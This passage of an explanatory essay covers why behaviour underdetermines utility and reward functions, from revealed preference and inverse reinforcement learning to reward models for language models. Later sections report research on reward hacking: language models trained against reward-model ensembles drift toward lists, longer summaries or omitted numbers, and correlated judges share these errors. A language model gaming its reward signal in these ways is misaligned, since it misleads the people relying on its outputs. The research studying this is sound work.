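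In 1982 the economist Hal Varian showed how to check an equivalent condition, that her purchases never imply a circular ranking of baskets. He used it to put bounds on how she would rank baskets she has never bought, such as 3 apples and 3 loaves. If her utility function is concave, so that she likes mixtures, the average of her two purchases (2.5 of each) is at least as good as the worse of them, and 3 of each is therefore better than at least one. Her purchases don't settle whether it is better than both. More days of shopping would narrow the bounds, but a finite list of purchases always leaves a gap between them. Afriat also proved that any list that passes his test fits a concave function, so purchases like these could never show that her utility function is not concave.

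Even an endless record of purchases would reveal only the client's ranking of baskets. If a function u fits the purchases, so does u³, which ranks the baskets in the same order but spaces them differently. Decisions under uncertainty depend on the spacing, which we can learn only from choices that involve risk. The client's indifference in the prize example fixes one ratio, u(4) = 2 × u(1). If we set u(1) = 1 and assume she is risk-averse, u(100) must be above 2 and at most 34. Her choice depends on whether u(100) is above or below 4, so these bounds, which are similar to Afriat's, don't settle it.

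### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

When people make decisions in sequence, each choice affects which choices they have later. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Economists work on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. One group inferred Danish drivers' preferences for cars to predict the effect of lower taxes on new cars, although Denmark had hardly varied those taxes.

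Researchers in both fields want the reward function so that they can predict what people will do in conditions nobody has observed. But functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions for those conditions.

Suppose that someone lives either on the mainland or on an island. Each year she stays where she is or takes the ferry across, and the ferry always arrives. Her reward is 1 for a year on the mainland, 2 for a year on the island, and 0 for a year in which she crosses. Her discount rate γ is 0.9. Staying on the island forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. From the mainland, crossing and then staying on the island is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying on the mainland is worth 10, so she crosses once and never returns.

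Now attach any number Φ to each place, called its potential, and change the reward for going from place s to place s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Computer scientists call this potential shaping. With Φ = 0 for the mainland and Φ = 20 for the island, the rewards become:

| What she does in a year | Original reward r | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the mainland | 1 | 0 | 1 |
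| Crosses to the island | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Stays on the island | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Crosses to the mainland | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The original function describes someone who enjoys living on the island. The shaped function, r′, describes someone who gets nothing from living there but loves the trip over and hates the trip back. The best policy is the same under both functions. From the mainland, crossing and staying is worth 18 + 0 = 18 under r′, and remaining on the mainland is worth 10, both the same as before. From the island, staying is now worth 0 instead of 20, and leaving for good is worth −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11 instead of 9, so staying is still better by 11.

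This works for every choice of Φ. Along any path, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where she starts, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

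Suppose next that the ferry still takes passengers but turns back every time. Under r, someone on the mainland should stay at home, which gives 1 a year instead of 0. But if the 18 in the table is a reward for boarding, she should board every year. Rawat and Rust make the general point that when the chances of moving between states change, functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour.

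If the 18 is a reward for reaching the island, a failed crossing earns 0 under r′ as well, and the two functions still agree. But as long as every ferry arrives, nobody can tell from her behaviour whether she likes boarding or arriving.

A change in her patience also distinguishes the functions. If her discount rate fell to 0.4, she would stay on the mainland under the original function, because staying totals 1.67 and crossing totals 1.33, but she would still take the 18 under the shaped function.

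### What noisy choices add

Someone who always takes the best action reveals very little about how much better it is. The islander would still leave the mainland if a year there were worth 1.7 or −50. An observer learns more if the islander sometimes takes a worse action, provided she does so in a known way.

In the usual model, the probability of an action in a given state is proportional to exp(Q/τ). Q is the action's total value, meaning its reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, and the temperature τ measures how random her choices are. It follows that

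log(probability of action a ÷ probability of action b) = (Q(a) − Q(b)) / τ

If she takes the ferry from the mainland in 90% of years, taking it is better than staying by τ log 9, or about 2.2τ.

Under this model, an observer who knows τ, the discount rate, the chances of moving between states and the exact frequency of every choice can tell two reward functions apart unless one is a potential-shaped version of the other, in which case both produce the same behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in 2021 in the language of machine learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend results of this kind from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, which can be continuous.

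The ferry example has four unknown rewards, but the observer sees only two independent frequencies: how often she leaves the mainland and how often she leaves the island. This leaves two numbers undetermined, which are the potentials of the two places.

One reward function that always fits the observed choices gives each action the logarithm of its own frequency, so boarding the ferry on the mainland earns log 0.9, about −0.11, and staying earns log 0.1, about −2.30. Under this function, the future makes no difference to her choice. It would be a poor explanation of her behaviour, but van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) found a good use for it in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Since shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the difference in value between two policies is the same under all the candidate functions.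 The observer can therefore use this one to calculate, in units of τ, how much she would lose by never leaving the mainland, without knowing why she leaves.

This holds only while the discount rate and the chances of moving between states stay the same. Suppose a slower boat also ran. If the company withdrew the ferry, all the candidates would give the same prediction of how often she took the slower boat. Their predictions would differ if the ferry stayed in service but stopped arriving.

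The noise doesn't quite determine the scale of the rewards either. Doubling every reward and doubling τ leaves all her choices as they were. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting τ to 1, which turns her randomness into the unit of reward. So a model of noisy choice fixes the scale only if the observer already knows, or decides, how noisy she is. (Whether such a unit is any use for comparing rival functions is a separate question.)

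We also don't learn where the noise in her choices comes from. Economists usually assume that she has reasons each year that the observer can't see, such as a sick relative on the mainland. Machine-learning researchers usually model her as liking to vary her choices. Kang proves that, with suitable units, the two models produce exactly the same behaviour. Other researchers treat the rarer choices as mistakes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because making her take the ferry every year would help her if she had stayed by mistake but not if she had stayed to look after someone.

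To choose one of the remaining functions, economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, typically at zero. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it does not limit what behaviour the model can describe. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The ferry example shows that both are right. If the observer sets the reward for crossing to 0, he recovers the original function. If he instead sets the reward for staying put to 0 in both places, he gets 8 for leaving the mainland and −11 for leaving the island. This second function fits her choices just as well, but if the ferry stopped reaching the island, he would predict that she keeps boarding it for 8 a year.

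In some cases, an action has a natural reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe work in which Lee and colleagues studied people who read fiction in paid instalments and set the reward for giving up the story to zero. This is plausible because someone who has stopped reading gets nothing more from the story. It is harder to think of an action worth zero in every situation of a person's life.

### When the chooser may be irrational

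All these results assume that the person is rational, or nearly rational with errors that follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows her policy perfectly, and they call a pair (p, R) compatible with that policy if applying p to R produces it.

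Their theorem that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour has a one-line proof: let p be the planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy the observer saw. For someone who moves to the island and stays there, these pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action over the long run | The original r |
| Ignores rewards, crosses to the island and stays | 0 for everything |
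| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the worst action over the long run | −r |

A machine built to help her would act very differently depending on which pair it chose. With the third it would copy her, and with the last it would have her cross back and forth every year, because −r penalises each year of staying put but not crossing. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any function. Since every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, the machine can't rule that one out.

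Suppose the observer thinks it a thousand times more likely that she is a competent islander than that she hates the island and plans backwards. A lifetime of watching her should not change those odds, because both hypotheses predict everything she does equally well. His confidence is reasonable, but it comes entirely from what he believed at the start. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is another action, and a person who does everything backwards would also answer backwards.

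Scientists meet similar trouble whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. From any compatible pair, a short extra instruction (apply p to R) produces her policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
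2. The three middle pairs in the table take only a short instruction to build from the policy. So they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. A pair that matched our own judgement of what she wants and where she goes wrong would have to contain much more. It would specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways her when she names a price, and why it sways her more for chocolate than for wine.

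If we prefer simpler pairs, we would therefore favour the middle pairs over the sensible one. Adding two minus signs to a program for a sensible pair also produces its opposite, the bad planner with the reversed rewards. The two pairs are almost equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she loves or hates the island.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the third step a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier opinions, about what counts as rational. The conjecture also fails in some cases, such as the ferry example, where "takes the best action" and four small numbers make a very short program. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that any reasonable language can briefly express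 operations like "apply this planner" or "reverse the sign". The point about opposites seems to deserve more weight than the conjecture, because it requires only a language with a short way of writing a minus sign and is damaging enough by itself.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation. For example, most of us assume that a person who fails to reach a goal did not want to fail. So despite the theorem, the adviser has no reason to take seriously the idea that his client plans backwards. But he should admit that he is relying on an assumption, and he can't expect her choices to show him if it is wrong.

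### Uncertain about values, or fond of a mixture?

There is another ambiguity even when the chooser is perfectly rational. Suppose that Alice is unsure what makes an evening worthwhile. She has 60% credence that only enjoyment matters and 40% that only learning does. Bob has no such doubts. He cares about both, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They can each go to a concert, a lecture or a documentary:

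| | Enjoyment | Learning | Alice's average, and Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lecture | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Documentary | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

If Alice averages the two functions by her credences, she picks the documentary, and so does Bob. They would also agree about every gamble. Write c₁ and c₂ for Alice's credences and u₁ and u₂ for the two functions. Then

c₁ × EU₁(A) + c₂ × EU₂(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o, given act A) × [c₁u₁(o) + c₂u₂(o)]

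The left side is how Alice values act A. The right side is the act's expected utility for Bob, who is certain of the function in square brackets. We could not tell Alice and Bob apart by their choices, however many evenings we watched.

We could tell them apart if somebody offered them evidence about what matters. If Alice could first find out whether enjoyment or learning was the right aim, she would choose the concert or the lecture accordingly and value the evening at 10, which is 3.6 more than the documentary gives her. Bob would pay nothing to find out. An adviser should therefore treat them differently, and help Alice think about her values before she chooses. But to detect the difference, he has to offer them a choice about whether to get such evidence, and assume that Bob wouldn't pay for a conversation about his values just because he enjoys it.

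We can't read Alice's credences from her choices either, because her choices depend only on the product of each function's credence and its unit. She would make the same choices with 30% credence in a function that doubled the numbers for enjoyment and 70% credence in one that multiplied the numbers for learning by four-sevenths.

### What narrows the candidates, and at what price

Watching the same person in different environments can remove the ambiguity that shaping leaves. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant if the chances of moving between states differ sufficiently. In the broken-ferry example, the ferry never arrives, so boarding and staying lead to the same place, and how often she boards depends only on the immediate reward for boarding compared with staying. Under the original function,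 boarding is worse than staying by 1 on the mainland and by 2 on the island. Knowing these two differences, the observer can use her behaviour in the years when the ferry did arrive to work out how much better a year on the island is. He could then add the same number to all four rewards without affecting her behaviour, but could make no other change.

For this to work, her rewards and her noise have to be the same in both environments. She also has to know that the ferry has stopped arriving. If she still believes it will reach the island, she will board because she likes the island, but the observer will conclude that she likes boarding. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption.

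Another way is to restrict what the reward can depend on. If rewards depend only on where she lives and not on what she does, the only possible shaping in the ferry example is to add the same constant to both places. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2018, relies on such a restriction. It trains a program to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and splits the resulting score into a reward and a potential. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A robot trained by an older method failed completely, while one trained with the new method's reward learned to crawl.

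Kang shows that for this to succeed, the reward must depend only on the state, every action must have only one possible outcome, the states must be suitably connected, and the training must reach its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the ambiguity returns. The islander's original function fails the first condition because a year on the mainland earns her 1 if she stays and 0 if she leaves.

Choices under uncertainty help in a different way. Laidlaw and Russell's 2021 paper *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She can err by treating a patient who is well or by failing to treat one who is ill. With a suitable choice of zero point and unit, a single number c between 0 and 1 describes how she weighs these mistakes. Unnecessary treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has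 a loss of 1 − c. She minimizes her expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

Doctors' treatment decisions reveal their preferences only when some cases are uncertain. If every test were conclusive, all doctors would treat the ill and send the others home, whatever their threshold c. But if a doctor treats a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 25% and sends home one whose chance is 15%, then her c lies between 0.15 and 0.25, which means she regards a missed heart attack as between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate c scales inversely with both the acceptable error and the density of cases near the threshold. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many decisions.

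They also allow for some imperfect doctors, such as one who ignores part of the patient's record. If the observer knows which rules the doctor is choosing among, he can still recover c. If he knows only a family of possible sets of rules, he must also make an assumption about how smoothly the sets vary. In all these cases the observer has to know the true probabilities. A doctor who thinks every risk is twice what it is, and treats when she believes the risk has reached 40%, makes the same choices as an accurate doctor who treats at 20%. The same problem arises in the prize example if someone thinks a 50% chance is 25%.

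Analysts can also prefer some functions to others before seeing any data. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later work, which Rawat and Rust describe, showed that this amounts to assuming that rewards are sparse, with most of them at or near zero. The assumption favours functions whose rewards have a small total when signs are ignored. In the ferry example, it favours the original function, whose total is 3, over the shaped one, whose total is 39. But infinitely many other functions also fit and have a total of 3, including one that gives 0 for both actions on the mainland, 0.89 for staying on the island and −2.11 for leaving it. Sparsity makes sense for a game in which a player scores only by winning, but it is much less obvious that most of what happens in a person's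 life has no value to them.

De Font-Reaulx's view that people value most things for the sake of other things is more promising for human beings. If human values have this generative structure, an observer can reject functions that fit a person's past choices but give unrelated values to everything else. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and it resembles how we understand each other in practice.

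It would help the adviser in the prize example, because his client presumably wants money for what it buys. If he knew she was saving for a house that cost 60 units, he could set aside the levelling-off function, under which 100 units are worth only about 10% more to her than 4. He would still have to judge whether the house was worth more than twice as much to her as anything she could do with 4 units, and her choices among 0, 1 and 4 units give him no evidence about that.

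## How far apart do functions that fit the same choices come in practice?

We chose the two functions in the prize example because they fit every choice the client has made but give different answers for the next one. Functions that fit real data equally well might give the same answers in most new cases. Economists have studied this by comparing people's choices at low and high stakes, and machine-learning researchers by training many reward models on the same human judgements.

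### Caution about small gambles

Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this caution has absurd consequences if it comes from a concave utility function of total wealth, in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Someone with such a function who would refuse this gamble at every level of wealth would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

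To see why, divide her wealth into blocks of $110. Her refusal means that the next $110 would be worth no more to her than the last $100 she has. Since her utility is concave, that last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it. If the block just below her present wealth is worth 1, then all the money she could ever gain is worth at most

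10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

The blocks she could lose are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, so the first eight add up to at least 11.4. Losing $880 would therefore hurt her more than any gain could help.

The argument doesn't require her to be this cautious at every level of wealth. If she would refuse the small gamble anywhere between $1,000 below her present wealth and $10,000 above it, then by the same arithmetic she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2 million.

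Hardly anyone would refuse that. But a function that gives sensible answers for large sums does not fit her refusal of the small bet. If her utility were the logarithm of her wealth, for example, she would refuse to risk losing $100 to win $110 only if she owned less than $1,100 in total.

According to Schechter's summary in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the problem arises for utility functions of wealth but not for functions of income. Suppose someone measures each outcome as a change from what she has now, and a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. She would refuse to risk losing $100 to win $110 at any level of wealth, but would risk losing $1,000 to win $2,500. Rabin suspected that such loss aversion explains most caution about small sums. Other economists object that Cox and Sadiraj's reply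 departs from part of the standard theory, because the same final wealth can have a different utility depending on where the person started.

Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many of the theories that economists have proposed as alternatives to expected utility, so giving up expected utility does not easily avoid the problem.

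Whichever side is right about the standard theory, a concave function of wealth and a loss-averse function of changes can both fit a person's refusal of the small gamble, yet they lead to opposite recommendations about the large one. But the theorem does not show how people actually choose. It assumes that she would refuse the small gamble over a range of wealth, and at any one time we can observe her only at the wealth she has.

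### The same gambles for higher stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested whether a function that fits people's choices at low stakes still fits them at high stakes. They gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who wants as much money as possible on average picks the safer lottery in the first four choices and then switches, while someone whose utility is the square root of the payment switches after six.

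The 212 participants were students and business-school faculty. After the ten low-stakes choices, they made the same choices with every payment multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Some did this hypothetically, some for cash, and some both ways. These are the average numbers of safe choices among those who did both:

| Multiple | People | Low stakes, cash | High stakes, hypothetical | High stakes, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
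| 20 | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

At the highest stakes, a third of the participants chose the risky lottery, which paid either $346.50 or $9, only when the $346.50 was certain.

This result counts against both functional forms in the prize example. Under the square root or any other power of the payment, multiplying all the payments by 20 multiplies all the utilities by the same number, so the choices should not change. The levelling-off form predicts too large a change. Holt and Laury calculate that a version which predicts five safe choices at low stakes predicts nine at 20 times those stakes, but people who played for 20 times the stakes in cash made an average of 6.0. The two forms fit about equally well for payments of a few dollars, but their predictions differed by four choices out of ten for payments of up to $77, and people's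 behaviour was between them.

Holt and Laury then fitted a hybrid of the two:

U(x) = [1 − exp(−a × x^(1−r))] / a

This becomes a power function as a approaches 0 and the levelling-off function when r is 0. With a = 0.029, r = 0.269 and some random error in people's choices, it closely matches most of the averages at all four levels of stakes. Holt and Laury offer it as an answer to Rabin because it explains caution over a few dollars without making absurd predictions for a few hundred.

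Outside that range, it does no better than the functions Rabin criticised. Its values can never exceed 1/a, which is about 34.5, and the utility of $80 is more than half of that. Anyone with this utility function would therefore prefer $80 to an even chance of a million dollars. The formula summarises the choices people made up to $346.50, but we have no reason to trust it for much larger sums.

In a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) questioned whether the stakes had caused the change, because everyone had played for low stakes before high ones and practice could have made them more cautious. They recruited 178 people, of whom 123 made the choices at the original stakes and then at ten times those stakes, while 55 made only the high-stakes choices. They measured caution by the r in x^(1−r), where a higher r means more caution.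 The average r was 0.37 at the original stakes, 0.74 at high stakes for people who had practised, and 0.57 at high stakes for people who had not. So a little over half of the apparent effect came from the stakes.

In a 2005 reply also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury ran a new experiment with 216 students, most of whom made only one set of ten choices. In groups of 48 who chose for real money, the average number of safe choices was 5.7 at low stakes and 6.7 at stakes 20 times as high. In groups of 36 who chose hypothetically, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. So both sides agree that people become more cautious when more real money is at stake, and disagree only about how much more cautious they become.

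The adviser in the prize example could ask his client what chance of 100 units she would find as good as 4 for sure. But the participants who imagined large payments chose much as they did for small ones, and became more careful only when the large payments were real. If the client is like them, her answer to this hypothetical question will make her seem bolder than she would be with real money at stake.

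### Reward models that pass the same test

With reward models, researchers can learn many functions from the same evidence, which no experiment with people allows. A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of a language model. To train one, researchers collect comparisons in which people say which of two outputs they prefer. They usually assume that people's judgements are noisy in the same way as the islander's choices, with scores in place of total values, and adjust the network until its scores predict the comparisons well. Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predictions, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change them.

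Researchers test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. They then use it to improve a language model's outputs, either by generating several and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. Both methods favour outputs unlike those that people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how differently such models extrapolate. They trained five language models from scratch in each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then turned each language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models agreed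 with people 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

Despite these nearly equal scores, two reward models from different initial training runs made different choices more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 outputs. Models from other initial runs also gave the chosen outputs significantly lower scores than models from the same run did, which suggests that the disagreements were not only between almost equally good outputs. Larger models did not close this gap. The reward models' rankings of new outputs became less alike as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the language model was free to move far from its starting point.

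Much smaller differences in training are enough to cause disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers froze the language model Gemma-2B-IT and trained only a small final scoring layer, ten times on the same data. The ten versions still gave substantially different scores to the same responses in a standard test set, and the differences were more than a constant shift. With different base models, the differences become systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families favour different values, even when trained on the same amount of data from the same source. The comparisons evidently do not fully determine the reward function, and the network's earlier training influences what they leave undetermined.

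When the models disagree about new outputs, some of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones or whether the errors matter. Finding out requires tasks with checkable answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five such tasks in *Whether or Where?*, including mathematics, science questions and short computer programs. They used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, drawn from a set of four language models, and measured how often the highest-scored answer was correct as the number of candidate answers grew.

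In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between just two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than random selection however many programs they chose from, and their accuracy fell by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by the time they were choosing among 32. The other seven models had no such problem with the same programs.

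So in 2026, choosing from a few dozen candidates usually does not backfire. Ordinary accuracy at ranking answers also predicted the failures almost as well as Gui and colleagues' measure, which uses only the highest-scored answers. This is more encouraging than Eisenstein and colleagues' results might suggest, but the test was milder. Gui and colleagues did not train a language model against the scores, and their tasks have right answers, whereas people use reward models largely for matters of taste and judgement.

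They also explain why good accuracy doesn't guarantee good results. Half the time, the highest-scoring of 32 candidates comes from about the top 2% of the score distribution, while a standard accuracy test covers the whole distribution. In one of their simulations, where the errors were largest for the worst outputs, choosing from more candidates eventually made the results worse even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A test with 32 candidates also cannot rule out a failure that would appear only with thousands.

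### Whether averaging helps

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used each ensemble to choose among summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average over five models from the same initial training run, and 90% with an average over five from different initial training runs.

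Taking the lowest of the five scores, so that an output does well only if every model likes it, was a little better than averaging for summaries when the models were small. Overall it was worse. (For the lowest score to mean anything, the researchers first had to remove the arbitrary constants, which they did by adding a small penalty that pulled each pair's scores towards zero.)

Neither method removed the errors that all five models shared. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the comparisons gave no reason to favour them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of all answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. All five reward models had extrapolated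 in the same wrong direction and scored these outputs too high, so taking the lowest score did not correct the error.

Recent work on language models as judges finds the same pattern. *OSReward* (2026) examines models that judge whether AI agents have completed tasks on a computer. The best judges mostly agreed with one another and made mistakes in the same hard cases, so a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show which judge to believe. If a verdict is just pass or fail, a judge that always says pass and a judge that always says fail would together achieve 100%.

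Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how little a correlated judge adds. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ, then their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of different models in one group was 0.24. At that level, 5 judges are worth about 2.6 independent ones, 100 are worth about 4, and no number is worth more than 4.2. Two copies of the same model with different training seeds were more alike still, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second copy was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. The judges' majority was wrong on 319 test items, and on 150 of them it would have been right without one cluster of similar judges. But the researchers had to know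 the correct answers to find that out.

### What agreement between models can tell us

Afrin and Shihab prove that we cannot detect shared errors from the scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an essay 8 out of 10. The scores would be the same whether the essay deserves an 8 and nobody has made an error, or it deserves a 5 and every judge has overrated it by 3. In general, we can add any amount to an output's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share, which averaging already reduces.

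The remaining errors do more damage the harder a system searches for a high score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judges' average error has variance v and its extremes are no more common than in a bell curve, then choosing the highest-scored of K candidates lowers expected quality by at most 2√(2v log K) compared with choosing the best one. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit by 41%. Adding judges lowers v, but not below the variance of the error they share.

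To find shared errors, researchers need evidence from outside the group, such as a program that checks answers or people who rate the new outputs. One outside judge may not be enough, because its random errors look exactly like an error that the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. The choice of measure can also change the results considerably. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was checking. When they used a different language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training had made the outputs worse.

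The same limits apply to people's preferences. If the adviser fitted the levelling-off formula to many random samples of his client's choices among 0, 1 and 4 units, he would get slightly different functions, and keeping the 4 units would be the better choice under nearly all of them. This agreement would come from the shape he had given them all, so he could not use it to learn anything about what 100 units are worth to her.

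## What happens when rival utility functions are averaged?

The adviser in the prize example gives equal credence to two utility functions that lead to opposite advice. When he is unsure what outcome an option will have, he averages over the possible outcomes. It seems natural for him to average over the client's possible utility functions too.

### Expected expected utility

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits the idea to Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who wanted a theory of people who learn what they like by trying it. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls the resulting quantity expected expected utility. For an option A,

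EEU(A) = the sum, over all candidate functions u, of (credence in u) × (expected utility of A under u)

The term "expected expected utility" repeats a word because it involves two averages, one over outcomes and one over possible utility functions. One can average the functions first and then treat the result as if it were the person's known utility function.

In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) uses this shortcut to design software that makes decisions for people. The program starts with a probability distribution over a user's possible utility functions. It can ask whether she would prefer some outcome for sure or a given chance of the best one, and it updates the distribution after each answer. When the burden of further questions would outweigh their benefit, it picks the option with the highest expected expected utility.

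*Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (Chris_Leong, 2019) explains the appeal of averaging utility functions. If you discovered that apples were twice as valuable as you had thought, you could act as if you had received twice as many apples. You could then treat uncertainty about values as uncertainty about quantities, which expected-value reasoning already handles.

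Another argument for averaging starts from axioms. Houlding imagines someone who has often eaten apples but never a banana, and doesn't know which she would prefer. He treats her choice as a two-stage lottery that first settles what she likes and then what she gets. If her preferences among such lotteries obey the usual axioms, she must rank her options by their average utility.

But these lotteries are strange. She has to compare an apple, supposing that she loves apples, with a banana, supposing that she loves bananas, and then compare gambles between such pairs. Nobody could offer her these gambles, because she can't choose what she likes. Houlding accepts that this is a lot to ask. The argument only works if she can make these comparisons, and if she can, they already determine how much a unit of one utility function is worth in units of the other.

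### The mean reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start with a prior over reward functions, update it on an expert's actions, and ask which policy would do best on average over the functions that remain possible. They prove that it is the best policy for the mean reward function, which gives each state the average of its possible rewards. Averaging therefore removes the need to compare every policy under every reward function.

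The proof takes two lines. For any policy, let w(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. So

return under R = the sum, over all states s, of w(s) × R(s)

average return = the sum, over all states s, of w(s) × (average of R(s)) = return under the mean reward

The second line uses only the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average return also has the highest return under the mean reward.

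The same proof works when rewards depend on actions, as in the ferry example. If someone on the mainland crosses once and stays on the island, the crossing has a weight of 1 and the years on the island have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the crossing is worth 0 and each year on the island is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4, the policy is worth either 18 or 36, with a mean of 27. Using the mean reward of 3 gives the same value, since 9 × 3 = 27.

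Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the theorem from finite sets of states to continuous ones, as long as total rewards are bounded. They use it to justify training a neural network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict the mean reward behind new behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, and the network's only input was gestures towards that place. Policies trained on the network's predictions closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards.

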